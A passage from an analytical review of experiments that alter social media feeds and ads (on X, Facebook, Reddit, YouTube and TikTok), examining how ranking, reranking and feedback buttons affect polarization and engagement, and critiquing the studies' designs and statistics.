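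Lam and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. At the midpoint, participants had seen none of their partners' ads. The final survey included some partner ads they had seen and others that had loaded further down the page than they scrolled. If the extension picked the replacement ads at random, chance largely determined which ones participants saw. If familiarity with particular ads increases interest, participants would rate the ads they had seen higher than the ones they hadn't.

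The researchers do not report that comparison. They found that participants slightly preferred ads they had not seen during the second week to ads they had. This is not evidence against a familiarity effect, because the unseen ads included participants' own, which people generally preferred.

Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that two weeks is short. They recommend at least four weeks for future studies, because people's growing acceptance of new ads might later level off or reverse. Participants reported rarely switching off the extension or using an incognito window, but Lam and colleagues note that some may have been reluctant to admit it.

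The researchers also point out that participants almost certainly saw their own ads on other devices, which they argue diluted the swap and probably made their result an underestimate. This is reasonable if exposure caused the rise, because more complete exposure should then have produced a larger one. But it doesn't help establish the cause. If the change in the survey's mixture of ads produced the rise, there was no effect of exposure to underestimate.

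### A longer experiment on Facebook

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, ran a similar experiment with a proper control group. After six weeks of recording, their extension replaced the Facebook ads of 538 people with ads it had recently collected from other users. It replaced each ad with itself for the 445 people in the control group. Both groups therefore experienced the same delays and technical restrictions, such as being unable to comment on the inserted ads.

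People who received other users' ads clicked less. The main estimate is a fall of 0.093 clicks a day, more than the control group's average of 0.067. A few very heavy clickers probably distorted this figure. When the researchers left out the top 1% of observations, the fall was 0.037 clicks a day, still more than half the control average. The main estimate is not significant at the 5% level under a cautious calculation that treats each person's days as related, but a version that compresses extreme values is.

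These losses had not shrunk after 19 weeks. A combined measure of ads viewed and clicked was 0.15 standard deviations lower over the first six weeks and 0.18 lower over the whole period. If people had quickly gotten used to strangers' ads, the difference should have narrowed.

This is evidence against the familiarity explanation, but the experiments differ in two important ways. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues drew replacement ads from a changing pool instead of from one partner, so participants had less chance to become familiar with particular ads. They also measured clicks, and someone can come to like an ad without clicking on it.

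The Facebook experiment did reveal how the algorithm reacted. The extension recorded Facebook's ads before replacing them, and the researchers measured the demographic distance between the user and each advertiser's usual audience. This distance grew by about 1.5% in the group receiving other users' ads, which suggests that the users' changed behaviour slightly affected Facebook's choices. Lam and colleagues could have looked for a similar change in the original ads they stored in their second week, but they do not report doing so.

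### A design that could settle the question

A better version of the study would assign half of the pairs to swap ads and leave the other half unswapped. In the unswapped pairs, the extension would replace every ad with itself. Everyone would rate their own ads and their partner's ads in both surveys, with the same proportion of each. The effect of exposure would then be:

effect = change in ratings of partners' ads in swapped pairs − the same change in unswapped pairs

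Suppose ratings of partners' ads rise from 2.5 to 3.0 in the swapped pairs and from 2.5 to 2.8 in the unswapped pairs, who never saw those ads while browsing. Exposure would account for 0.2 of the 0.5-point rise in the swapped pairs. The other 0.3 would come from something that affected both groups, such as seeing similar ads in the first survey.

The extension could also hold back a random fifth of each partner's ads until the final survey. If people preferred the ads they had already seen to those held back, the likely reason would be familiarity with those particular ads. If they liked both equally, and more than the unswapped group did, they had probably got used to that kind of ad.

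Neither comparison would show that familiarity explains the success of targeted ads. Repetition might make people more interested in strangers' ads, while their own ads succeed because they are relevant. The researchers would also need to vary how often participants see their own ads, for instance by repeating some and hiding others at random. If repetition made little difference to people's interest in their own ads, familiarity could not explain much of why targeted ads succeed.

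Such a study need not be very large. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 200 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.42 points. The original study cost roughly $45 per person who finished, so 400 people would cost about $18,000, though participants would probably need higher pay for a longer study. Detecting an effect of 0.2 points would take nearly 900 people per group.

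Other experiments address questions that a swap cannot answer. Farronato (2026), in *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization*, registered a plan to offer some people $25 to switch to the personalization setting they like less, then test whether the experience changes their preference. Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026), in *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, registered an experiment in which three groups of 400 people spend three months with no display ads, with ads based only on the page they are viewing, or with ordinary targeted ads. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of personal targeting better than a swap does, because neither group receives ads meant for a particular stranger. The researchers also record purchases, which matter more to advertisers than whether people find an ad interesting.

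## Reordering, removing and adding posts in real feeds

Swapping Nora's advertisements doesn't change the posts around them. To make her feed calmer, researchers can hide posts, move them, add new ones or edit existing ones. The method they choose limits how much they can change what she sees.

### What each change does to ten posts

Suppose X sends Nora ten posts, A to J, in that order. Posts B, E and I express anger. Nora reads six posts and closes the page.

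| Change | New order | Angry posts among the first six |
|---|---|---|
| None | A B C D E F G H I J | 2 |
| Hide the angry posts | A C D F G H J | 0 |
| Move them down | A C D F G H J B E I | 0 |
| Move them up | B E I A C D F G H J | 3 |
| Insert another angry post, K | A B K C D E F G H I J | 3 |
| Rewrite B and E in a calm tone | A B C D E F G H I J | 0 |

Nora sees the same first six posts whether the extension hides the angry posts or moves them down. If she keeps reading, hiding them ends the slate after seven posts and makes X load the next slate sooner, whereas moving them down leaves all three angry posts for her to see at the bottom. To keep them from someone who reads whole slates, researchers have to hold them back for a later slate.

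An extension can move posts down as long as the slate contains enough other posts to fill the screen, but it can move up only posts that X has already sent. This slate has three angry posts, so reordering can never show Nora more than three, even if X's inventory holds thousands. If she reads all ten posts in the slate, reordering changes only the order in which she sees them.

Researchers can raise the limit a little by simulating scrolling to fetch more of Nora's feed. Beyond that, they have to insert posts from elsewhere. They can take posts that X's algorithm selected for other participants. They can collect posts from public accounts, which gives them more to choose from but no evidence that X would have shown those posts to anyone like Nora. Or they can write the posts themselves, as Outer Limits allows on Reddit. An inserted post can also replace an existing one, which keeps the feed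 the same length.

Editing changes a post but not its position in the feed. Researchers can measure the influence of apparent popularity by altering only the number of likes shown on a post. Rewriting the text is harder to justify, since participants would believe that a relative or a senator had written something they never wrote. None of the experiments described below changed the wording of posts.

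### Hiding toxic posts

Before their advertising study, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested the simplest of these changes, removal, in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2022). Their extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants with less toxic feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement.

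If people spend less time on a platform when harmful posts are hidden, the company may lose advertising income, which could discourage it from cleaning up its feed voluntarily. But people may leave sooner simply because hiding posts leaves them less to read. Researchers can separate this effect from the effect of removing harmful content by adding a second control group in which the extension hides the same number of harmless posts. Spending less time on a platform is not necessarily a loss to users, who may have kept reading an ugly argument without enjoying it.

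### Scoring posts with a language model

Toxicity classifiers look for insults and threats, but a politely worded post can still argue that the other party should never be allowed to govern. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, wanted to catch such posts too. They had a large language model check political posts on X for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy:

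- dislike of the other party's supporters
- willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain
- willingness to use violence against the other side
- support for candidates of one's own party who ignore democratic practices
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with the other side
- scepticism about facts that favour the other side

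The researchers trained a small model to pick out political posts, using 45,000 posts labelled by GPT-4, then checked it against human judgments of 300 others. It found 90.5% of the posts that people considered political, and people judged 92.1% of the posts it flagged to be political.

The software then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer one yes-or-no question per attitude for each political post. The researchers scored each post by its number of "yes" answers and counted it as hostile if it scored at least four out of eight. The software sent up to ten posts with each question, so ten political posts needed eight requests instead of 80. If an answer took longer than eight seconds, the software recorded the attitude as absent, so slow responses could make the extension miss a hostile post but never flag a harmless one.

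A post sneering at the other party's voters could meet the threshold of four out of eight without endorsing violence or a rigged election, because dislike of opponents, general distrust, avoidance of contact and slanted treatment of facts tend to appear together. The question about facts was also broad, since its definition included posts that discuss a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", which covers most political opinion. The experiment therefore tested the effect of partisan hostility in general more than that of openly antidemocratic posts.

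### Ten days of calmer or angrier feeds

Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel in July and August 2024. That period included the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, according to Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*. The 1,256 people who finished were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their For You feeds were political when they signed up. The extension only recorded for the first three days. Over the next seven, it reduced hostile posts for half of the 727 people in one experiment and increased them for half of the 529 in the other. The remaining participants served as controls.

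During the first three days, 32% of the posts participants saw were political and 10.6% were hostile. For the reduction, Piccardi and colleagues calculated how far to move each hostile post as follows:

places moved down = position × score × 10

A post in fourth place with a score of 5 would move down 200 places. The average participant saw 158 posts a day, so few people reached it. The server stored the moved posts and put them back if someone scrolled far enough without a break. Participants in this group saw 91.2% fewer hostile posts than their controls.

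The researchers removed no posts, as Stanford University (2025) stresses. But a post 200 places down was effectively hidden from most participants, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes the posts as removed.

The other experiment was constrained by the limit on moving posts up. The researchers couldn't access X's full inventory, so they inserted a hostile post about once in every 30 posts. The software picked each one at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts that X had recommended to other participants of the same political leaning in the previous 24 hours. This raised exposure by 23.1%. This half of the study tested insertion, although news reports describe the study as reordering.

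| Effect compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while browsing | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while browsing | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while browsing | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Participants rated warmth and emotion on scales from 0 to 100. They gave the first ratings in a survey and the rest in short questions within the feed. These exact figures come from the 2024 version of the paper. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Science*, reports a shift of about two degrees in each direction.

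The two main results are narrowly statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the increase. The true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimates. Two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone.

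If the averages are a fair guide, participants normally saw about 17 hostile posts a day. One group then saw about 15 fewer and the other about four more, yet their feelings shifted by similar amounts. Each inserted post may have had more effect than each removed one because the software chose the inserted posts from the highest-scoring ones. But the confidence intervals are so wide that the real effects may not have been similar.

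It is also unclear how much of the warming came from less hostility and how much from less politics. A third of the political posts were hostile. If other posts replaced these in the usual proportions, the political share of the feed would have fallen from 32% to about 25%. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a group in which the extension moves down an equal number of civil political posts.

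Participants do not seem to have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, with similar shares in every group. A program trained on the written answers could not predict whether a person's feed had been altered. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and none of the seven other attitudes on the researchers' list, such as support for partisan violence, had changed significantly.

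Piccardi and colleagues compare their results to three years or more of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, agrees that a two-degree shift might look small but is meaningful. The comparison gives a sense of scale but can mislead, because the national trend has lasted for decades, whereas the final survey was the day after the experiment ended. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effect persists.

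The experiment was too small to establish how calmer feeds would affect engagement on X. In the 2024 version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on the site, compared with 46.8 minutes for their control group, and liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Decoder reports a slight fall in both time and likes. A real 10% drop in time spent would matter a great deal to a platform, and the earlier experiment on toxic posts found a change in the same direction.

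### Five ways to improve a feed

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five ranking algorithms, or rankers, on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues chose three of them through a competition judged by academics. They added two based on classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, which paid for part of that work.

Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they seemed likely to bring people together. Jigsaw's classifiers scored each one for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the ranker averaged the six scores. The researchers dropped a seventh classifier, for nuance, after finding that it mostly measured comment length.

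Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average and subtracted two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

"Manipulation" here means a group of classifiers that detect fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Suppose a calm explanation scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for manipulation and 0.1 for toxicity, while an angry personal story scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The first ranker would put the story first. The second would give the explanation 0.45 and the story 0.10, so it would put the explanation first.

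Both of these rankers moved posts by an average of about 30% of the slate's length, or 15 places in a slate of 50. Random shuffling would move them by about a third of the slate's length, so the new order within each slate was probably only weakly related to the platform's. Researchers would need a group whose posts were shuffled to tell whether an effect came from promoting good posts or from abandoning the platform's order.

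Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts. Some replacements showed a party or its supporters doing something unexpected, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Others took a position the participant would disagree with but came from a source they would probably agree with, or took a position they would agree with but came from a source they would probably disagree with. The team used chatbots to draft the list of sources, and the final list had 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 X accounts and 95 Reddit communities.

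Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with other posts on such issues, chosen to appeal to both parties. The team used GPT-4o-mini to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each possible replacement. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both. The team did not systematically check these estimates, so the posts may have had less appeal across party lines than the name suggests.

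Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets rated highly for reliability, up to 15% of what a participant saw in a day, and removed nothing. Half came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and right. The ranker then matched the posts to topics in the participant's feed without preserving that balance, so a reader of mostly conservative posts may have received more conservative news.

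The control group had 2,729 members and the five other groups had between 1,312 and 1,444 each, which adds up to 9,709 people with data from the extension. The recruitment records list 9,701 people who kept the extension for at least a week, of whom 9,386 had also completed the first survey. Stray and colleagues do not explain the eight-person difference between the first two totals, which is too small to affect the results.

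### A small fall in polarization

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly a person feels toward their own party and toward the other party. The researchers measured it with an index that also covered how comfortable people felt having friends from each party. The next table shows the effects on this index and on an index of good experiences on social media, both in standard deviations, and on minutes of use per day. An asterisk marks a result that would arise less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect.

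| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
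| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Across all five rankers, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant change. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, but this change alone was not significant by the usual standard. Stray and colleagues observe that participants grew warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant separately.

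This is weak evidence that the rankers work. The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if nothing has changed. All five estimates point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rankers share a control group. If that group happened to become unusually hostile, all five rankers would look effective.

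The similarity to the X experiment also helps, but less than it seems to. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 found by Piccardi and colleagues and suggest that such results may be replicable. But the 1.5 measures the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, while the 2.1 measures only warmth towards the other party. If a participant cooled towards her own party and felt no different about the other, that would count as an improvement only on Stray and colleagues' measure.

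Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing polarization, mostly single sessions, narrowed the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees. They argue in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that those effects wear off, while the effects of a new algorithm are permanent and might compound. "Permanent" is too strong, because the last survey took place while the feeds were still altered. It can show that an effect lasts through months of exposure, but not that it would continue after the ranker is removed. There is also no sign of compounding, since several months of these rankers had no larger effect than a week of the intervention on X, although the interventions were too different for a fair comparison.

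Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even among people who received extra news. Participants judged only five headlines in each survey, though, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

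Stray and colleagues report that trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The survey question ran from 0 for "Most people can be trusted" to 100 for "You can't be too careful", so a rise means more trust only if the researchers reversed the scale before analysing it, and they do not mention doing so.

### More time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit

Facebook use fell by 0.37 minutes a day (roughly 7%) and Reddit use by 0.20 minutes (roughly 11%), while X use rose by 0.32 minutes (roughly 11%). The changes in minutes are small, but so was participants' use in the monitored browser, which averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and 1.8 on Reddit.

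These totals probably do not describe all five rankers. They match the combined results for the two bridging rankers almost to the last digit, even though the full data set has 1.6 million daily records and the bridging data set has 0.9 million. The likely cause is that the statistical model compares people on the same date and the same number of days after their start. The control group's days were counted from the start of the bridging rankers, a month before the other three began, so people assigned to those three had almost no one in the control group to be compared with. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X.

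The separate estimates still support the main point that a platform's own ranking does not always maximize the time people spend on it. Four of the five rankers appear to have increased time on X, two of them significantly. The increase disappears among people who had used X for five minutes a week or less beforehand, so it came from more regular users. Diverse Approval reduced time on X, and nobody has explained why.

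People can spend more time on a site without liking it better. Across the five rankers, participants reported slightly worse experiences when asked questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news upsets people, that surprising political posts can be unpleasant, and that posts from strangers may displace ones people value. The last explanation does not fit the Diverse Approval ranker, which also brought in posts from strangers but did not detectably worsen participants' experiences.

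The ranker that combined bridging with a penalty for toxicity looks best overall. It reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, without a significant decline in people's experiences. But Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its effect on polarization from that of Uprank Bridging alone, so the evidence that the penalty reduced polarization further is weak.

### Who decides what people should see less of

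Both teams tried to change how Americans felt about their political opponents during an election campaign. Participants in the X experiment knew that the extension would alter their feeds, but not whether they would see more or fewer hostile posts. A critic could question a university team's right to choose, on its own or with a language model, which political posts people should see less of.

Piccardi and colleagues reply that X already controls the order of people's feeds. They argue that their study added no extra risk, because one group saw less hostility and the other saw only posts already on X. They are right that every feed must have some order, and that X's users did not choose the present one. Their claim about risk is harder to accept, because X had not put the inserted posts in these people's feeds, and their own results show that those posts made people angrier, sadder and colder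 towards the other party.

Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News that the team removed no posts because "there might be censorship concerns". Unlike a deleted post, a post that was moved down stayed on the author's profile, where Nora could still find it. But moving posts down cut exposure by 91.2%, so the difference might matter little to the author.

Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it or enforce consensus. Their rankers still depend on a definition of "constructive". Jigsaw's moral outrage classifier detects anger at people or organizations that seem to violate the author's ethical values. A furious post by tenants whose landlord left them without heating would probably score high, and the ranker with the toxicity penalty would move it down a little. Whether it should do so is a political question that doesn't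 depend on the classifier's accuracy.

A rule applied to everyone can still affect the two parties differently. In the X experiment, the model labelled 34.3% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 28.5% in Democrats' feeds. Republicans may have received more hostile posts, or the model may have detected hostility more readily in posts from the right. The researchers found no difference between the parties in how much people's feelings changed, but only 425 participants were Republicans, spread over four groups, so the study could have missed even a fairly large difference.

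Researchers can also let users decide how their feeds change. The Alexandria extension, for example, lets them choose from a library of 78 values. Nora could ask for more posts that show care for others, and so correct some of the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found between people's values and those X promotes. This largely answers the charge of steering, but researchers lose control over the result. Someone who enjoys being angry at the other party can leave the posts that provoke that anger where they are, or choose values that bring in more of them.

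## Switching the feed's mode and changing what the algorithm learns

An extension that reranks Nora's feed replaces X's ranking with the researchers' own. Researchers can also leave the ranking to the platform. They can keep people on one of the feeds it already offers, or change what it learns about them and observe how its recommendations change. The second method addresses Nora's last question, whether changing her habits would change her feed.

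### Where each intervention enters the loop

What a platform shows people affects what they choose, and what they choose affects what it shows them next.

| Step | What happens | What researchers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | X sends Nora a slate of posts | Which of X's feeds she gets, or the slate itself once it arrives |
| Chosen | She reads, replies and follows accounts | Her behaviour, by asking or paying her to act differently |
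| Learned | X adds her actions to her history | The signals X receives, for example by sending "not interested" |
| Shown again | X ranks the next slate with the longer history | Nothing, since this is the result they want to record |

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* explains why this circularity hampers research on persuasion. Experiments that assign one group a video and another group something else avoid the problem, but they show only what would happen if nobody had a choice. Both methods in this section still let people choose what to read or watch.

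### One week on each timeline

After the observation week, Wang and colleagues continued their audit of X for two more weeks. In the first, their extension restricted each participant's homepage to either the For You or the Following timeline, chosen at random. In the second, it switched everyone to the other timeline. Participants could still visit profiles and other parts of the site. Of the 822 people who signed up, 243 completed the first week and 218 completed both.

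Links to news appeared in 3.26% of the tweets people saw in their Following week and 0.94% of those they saw in their For You week. During the For You week, people loaded about 709 more tweets and liked, reposted or commented about 20 more times, but saw about 30 fewer tweets with news links.

The researchers also compared the news sources, using ratings from −42 (most liberal) to +42 (most conservative). To measure how well a source matched a reader's politics, they multiplied its rating by the reader's position, from −3 to +3. *The New York Times*, rated −8.13, scores 24.39 for an extremely liberal reader and −8.13 for a slightly conservative one. The news in the For You week matched people's politics less well by this measure, and it came from less extreme sources. These findings partly overlap, because a more extreme source on the reader's own side raises both measures.

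Wang and colleagues describe the news the algorithm showed as lower in quantity and higher in quality. They had predicted the lower quantity, but had expected the sources to be more extreme, more like-minded and less reliable. However, the difference in reliability was not statistically significant, and the researchers rated only links to known news sites. They did not count angry political posts without links, so their result is compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's algorithm amplified anger.

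Participants' trust in the news and their views of the platform's bias hardly changed. Their satisfaction with X fell from 3.38 out of 5 in the observation week to 3.23 on Following and 3.21 on For You. Wang and colleagues think people disliked losing the choice of timeline, since 43% had used both before. This is plausible, but the observation week always came first and no group kept both timelines throughout, so people may simply have tired of the study.

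### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used payment instead of software to keep people on one feed. In July 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to For You or Following and offered them $2.50 to stay there and answer a second survey about seven weeks later. Instructions like this cost little and can cover phones, which an extension can't reach. The final sample had 4,965 people, about 20 times as many as the audit by Wang and colleagues.

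The researchers used a browser extension only to record data. At the end of each survey, participants could earn extra money by running it on a computer, where it saved the first 100 posts from both of their feeds. In the first survey 784 people did so, and 599 did in the second. The extension also recorded which feed they were using, and 89% were on their assigned feed. In the full sample, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

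Before the study, 76% of participants used For You and 24% used Following. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore run two experiments at once, switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives effects in standard deviations and compares people by the feed they were assigned. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
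|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For example, 25.2% of those who switched to For You called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on Following. The changes seem to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

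The recorded feeds may explain the shift. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of For You and 14.6% of Following, while the liberal share differed by only one percentage point. News organizations accounted for 26.7% of posts in Following but 11.3% in For You, while political activists accounted for 21.5% and 27.3%, respectively. This helps reconcile the study with the one Wang and colleagues ran a few months later. For You could carry more moderate news links and still be more partisan overall if activists' posts replaced news.

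Switching the algorithm off did not undo its apparent effect, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an equal shift in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. People who switched to For You followed more conservative activists. By the end, their Following feeds contained 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on Following. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts from those accounts. This could also explain why a study run with Meta found no change in political attitudes when it switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

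The explanation is reasonable, but the study compared people who had chosen Following with people who had stayed on X's default. It did not switch anyone's algorithm on and then off again. The people who had chosen Following were older, better educated and used X more. Reweighting the sample to make the groups alike on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but people who change a default may still differ in ways no survey recorded, such as how much they want to control what they read.

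### What a switch bundles together

Like the paired comparisons described earlier, a switch from Following to For You mixes the effect of adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow with the effect of ranking. The combined effect is enough for a user deciding which tab to open, but a regulator deciding what X should change in its system needs to know the effect of each part.

An extension could separate some of the parts by adding a third condition:

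| Feed | Whose posts | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Followed accounts | Newest first |
| For You with strangers' posts hidden | Followed accounts | X's ranking |
| Full For You | Followed accounts and strangers | X's ranking |

The first two feeds differ in how X selects and orders posts from the same accounts, and the last two differ mainly in whether they include strangers' posts. The extension would have to fetch extra posts for the middle group, whose feed would otherwise be much shorter.

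The measured effect of switching feeds can also depend on when a study runs and how long it lasts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed that shows people only influential accounts they had already reposted. This feed reduced engagement by 1.5 reposts per user on average, but raised it in about a third of the months simulated. A study that gives people a single week on each timeline could fall in an unusual month. According to research that Stray and colleagues cite, people also need about three months to adjust, which is longer than either study on X lasted.

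### Randomizing what YouTube's buttons do

A mode switch changes the first step of the loop. Users can influence the third step with feedback buttons, which let them tell the platform that they did not want what it showed them. On YouTube, they can dislike a video, mark it "Not interested", remove it from their watch history or choose "Don't recommend channel".

From December 2021 to June 2022, Mozilla tested all four signals with RegretsReporter, an extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes how the extension randomly assigned 22,722 volunteers to six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals. In the control group, pressing it sent nothing, and the sixth group had no extra button. The control group's dummy button let the researchers compare the videos people rejected in that group with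 those people rejected in the others.

In all, 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each. Mozilla paired each rejected video with those YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations each signal prevented:

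| Signal | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla concluded that YouTube's controls were inadequate. The ranking of the four signals is informative, but the percentages of bad recommendations prevented may be too low because the assistants mostly judged pairs that a model had selected. About 22% of the pairs they judged were bad, compared with an estimated 2.3% of all pairs in the control group. Suppose two groups each get 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are bad in the group without a button and 100 are bad in the group with one. If assistants judge all the bad pairs and 200 harmless ones from each group, the bad share falls from 50% to 33%, so the button seems to prevent a third of bad recommendations when it actually prevents half.

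Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* also reports a comparison that doesn't depend on these judgments: videos from the rejected video's own channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the "Don't recommend channel" group. The button therefore removed roughly three quarters of these recommendations, although many users would expect it to remove them all.

How much one click should do is also debatable. Mozilla acknowledges that someone who rejects a gory film clip may still want other horror films. A YouTube spokesperson quoted in Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* objected that the study did not consider how YouTube's systems "actually work".

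### Later tests with artificial accounts

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that the "Not interested" button worked much better than it had in Mozilla's test, where it was one of the weakest. Sock puppets first watched many videos on one topic, then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. The two results differ partly because the puppets pressed the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over several months and otherwise watched what they liked. Many people may never press the button, since 44% of the YouTube users surveyed for the 2023 study did not know it existed.

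Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's mobile app in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They copied an account's viewing history into several new accounts by replaying the data the app had sent to TikTok, so the copies started out alike. In a test with cooking videos, the feed was 30.5% cooking for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was close to the level for accounts with no interest in cooking.

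The researchers then had some accounts start watching their old topic again. After a period of skipping, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs, including all five for cooking but only two of five for sports betting. It came back less often after "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call the topic's return a relapse. That word fits someone trying to stop gambling, but if someone has changed their mind about cooking, the algorithm should bring the topic back.

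### Asking Facebook for fewer ads on a topic

*Why am I Still Seeing This* tests a similar control for advertisements. In early 2024, Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova recruited 201 Facebook users and assigned each a topic, either parenting or body weight control. They asked a randomly chosen half to mark "See less" for their topic. Participants shared eight ads from their feeds beforehand, seven immediately afterwards and seven a week later, 3,868 ads in total.

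| Ads related to the topic | Before | A week after |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, control | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, control | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the study was too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the button is ineffective. The change in the share of related ads was 8.5 percentage points lower than in the control group for parenting and 5.6 points lower for body weight, so both estimates point to fewer unwanted ads. With only seven ads per person in a round, a single ad changes someone's share by 14 points.

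The researchers had also asked participants who saw no related ads at first to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers or WeightWatchers, which share data about visits with Facebook. These visits may explain why ads about body weight rose in both groups. Because of the visits, many participants were also telling Facebook to show less of a topic while their browsing suggested interest in it. Real users do this too, but a test without the visits would measure the button's effect more cleanly.

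Facebook's explanations did little to help users correct its choice of ads. For 67% of ads for local businesses or events, "Why am I seeing this ad?" gave only generic reasons such as age, gender, language or living in the United States. The researchers suspect that Facebook's AI now picks the audience without any targeting criteria it could list, though they could not tell which ads it had targeted this way.

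### Playing news in the background

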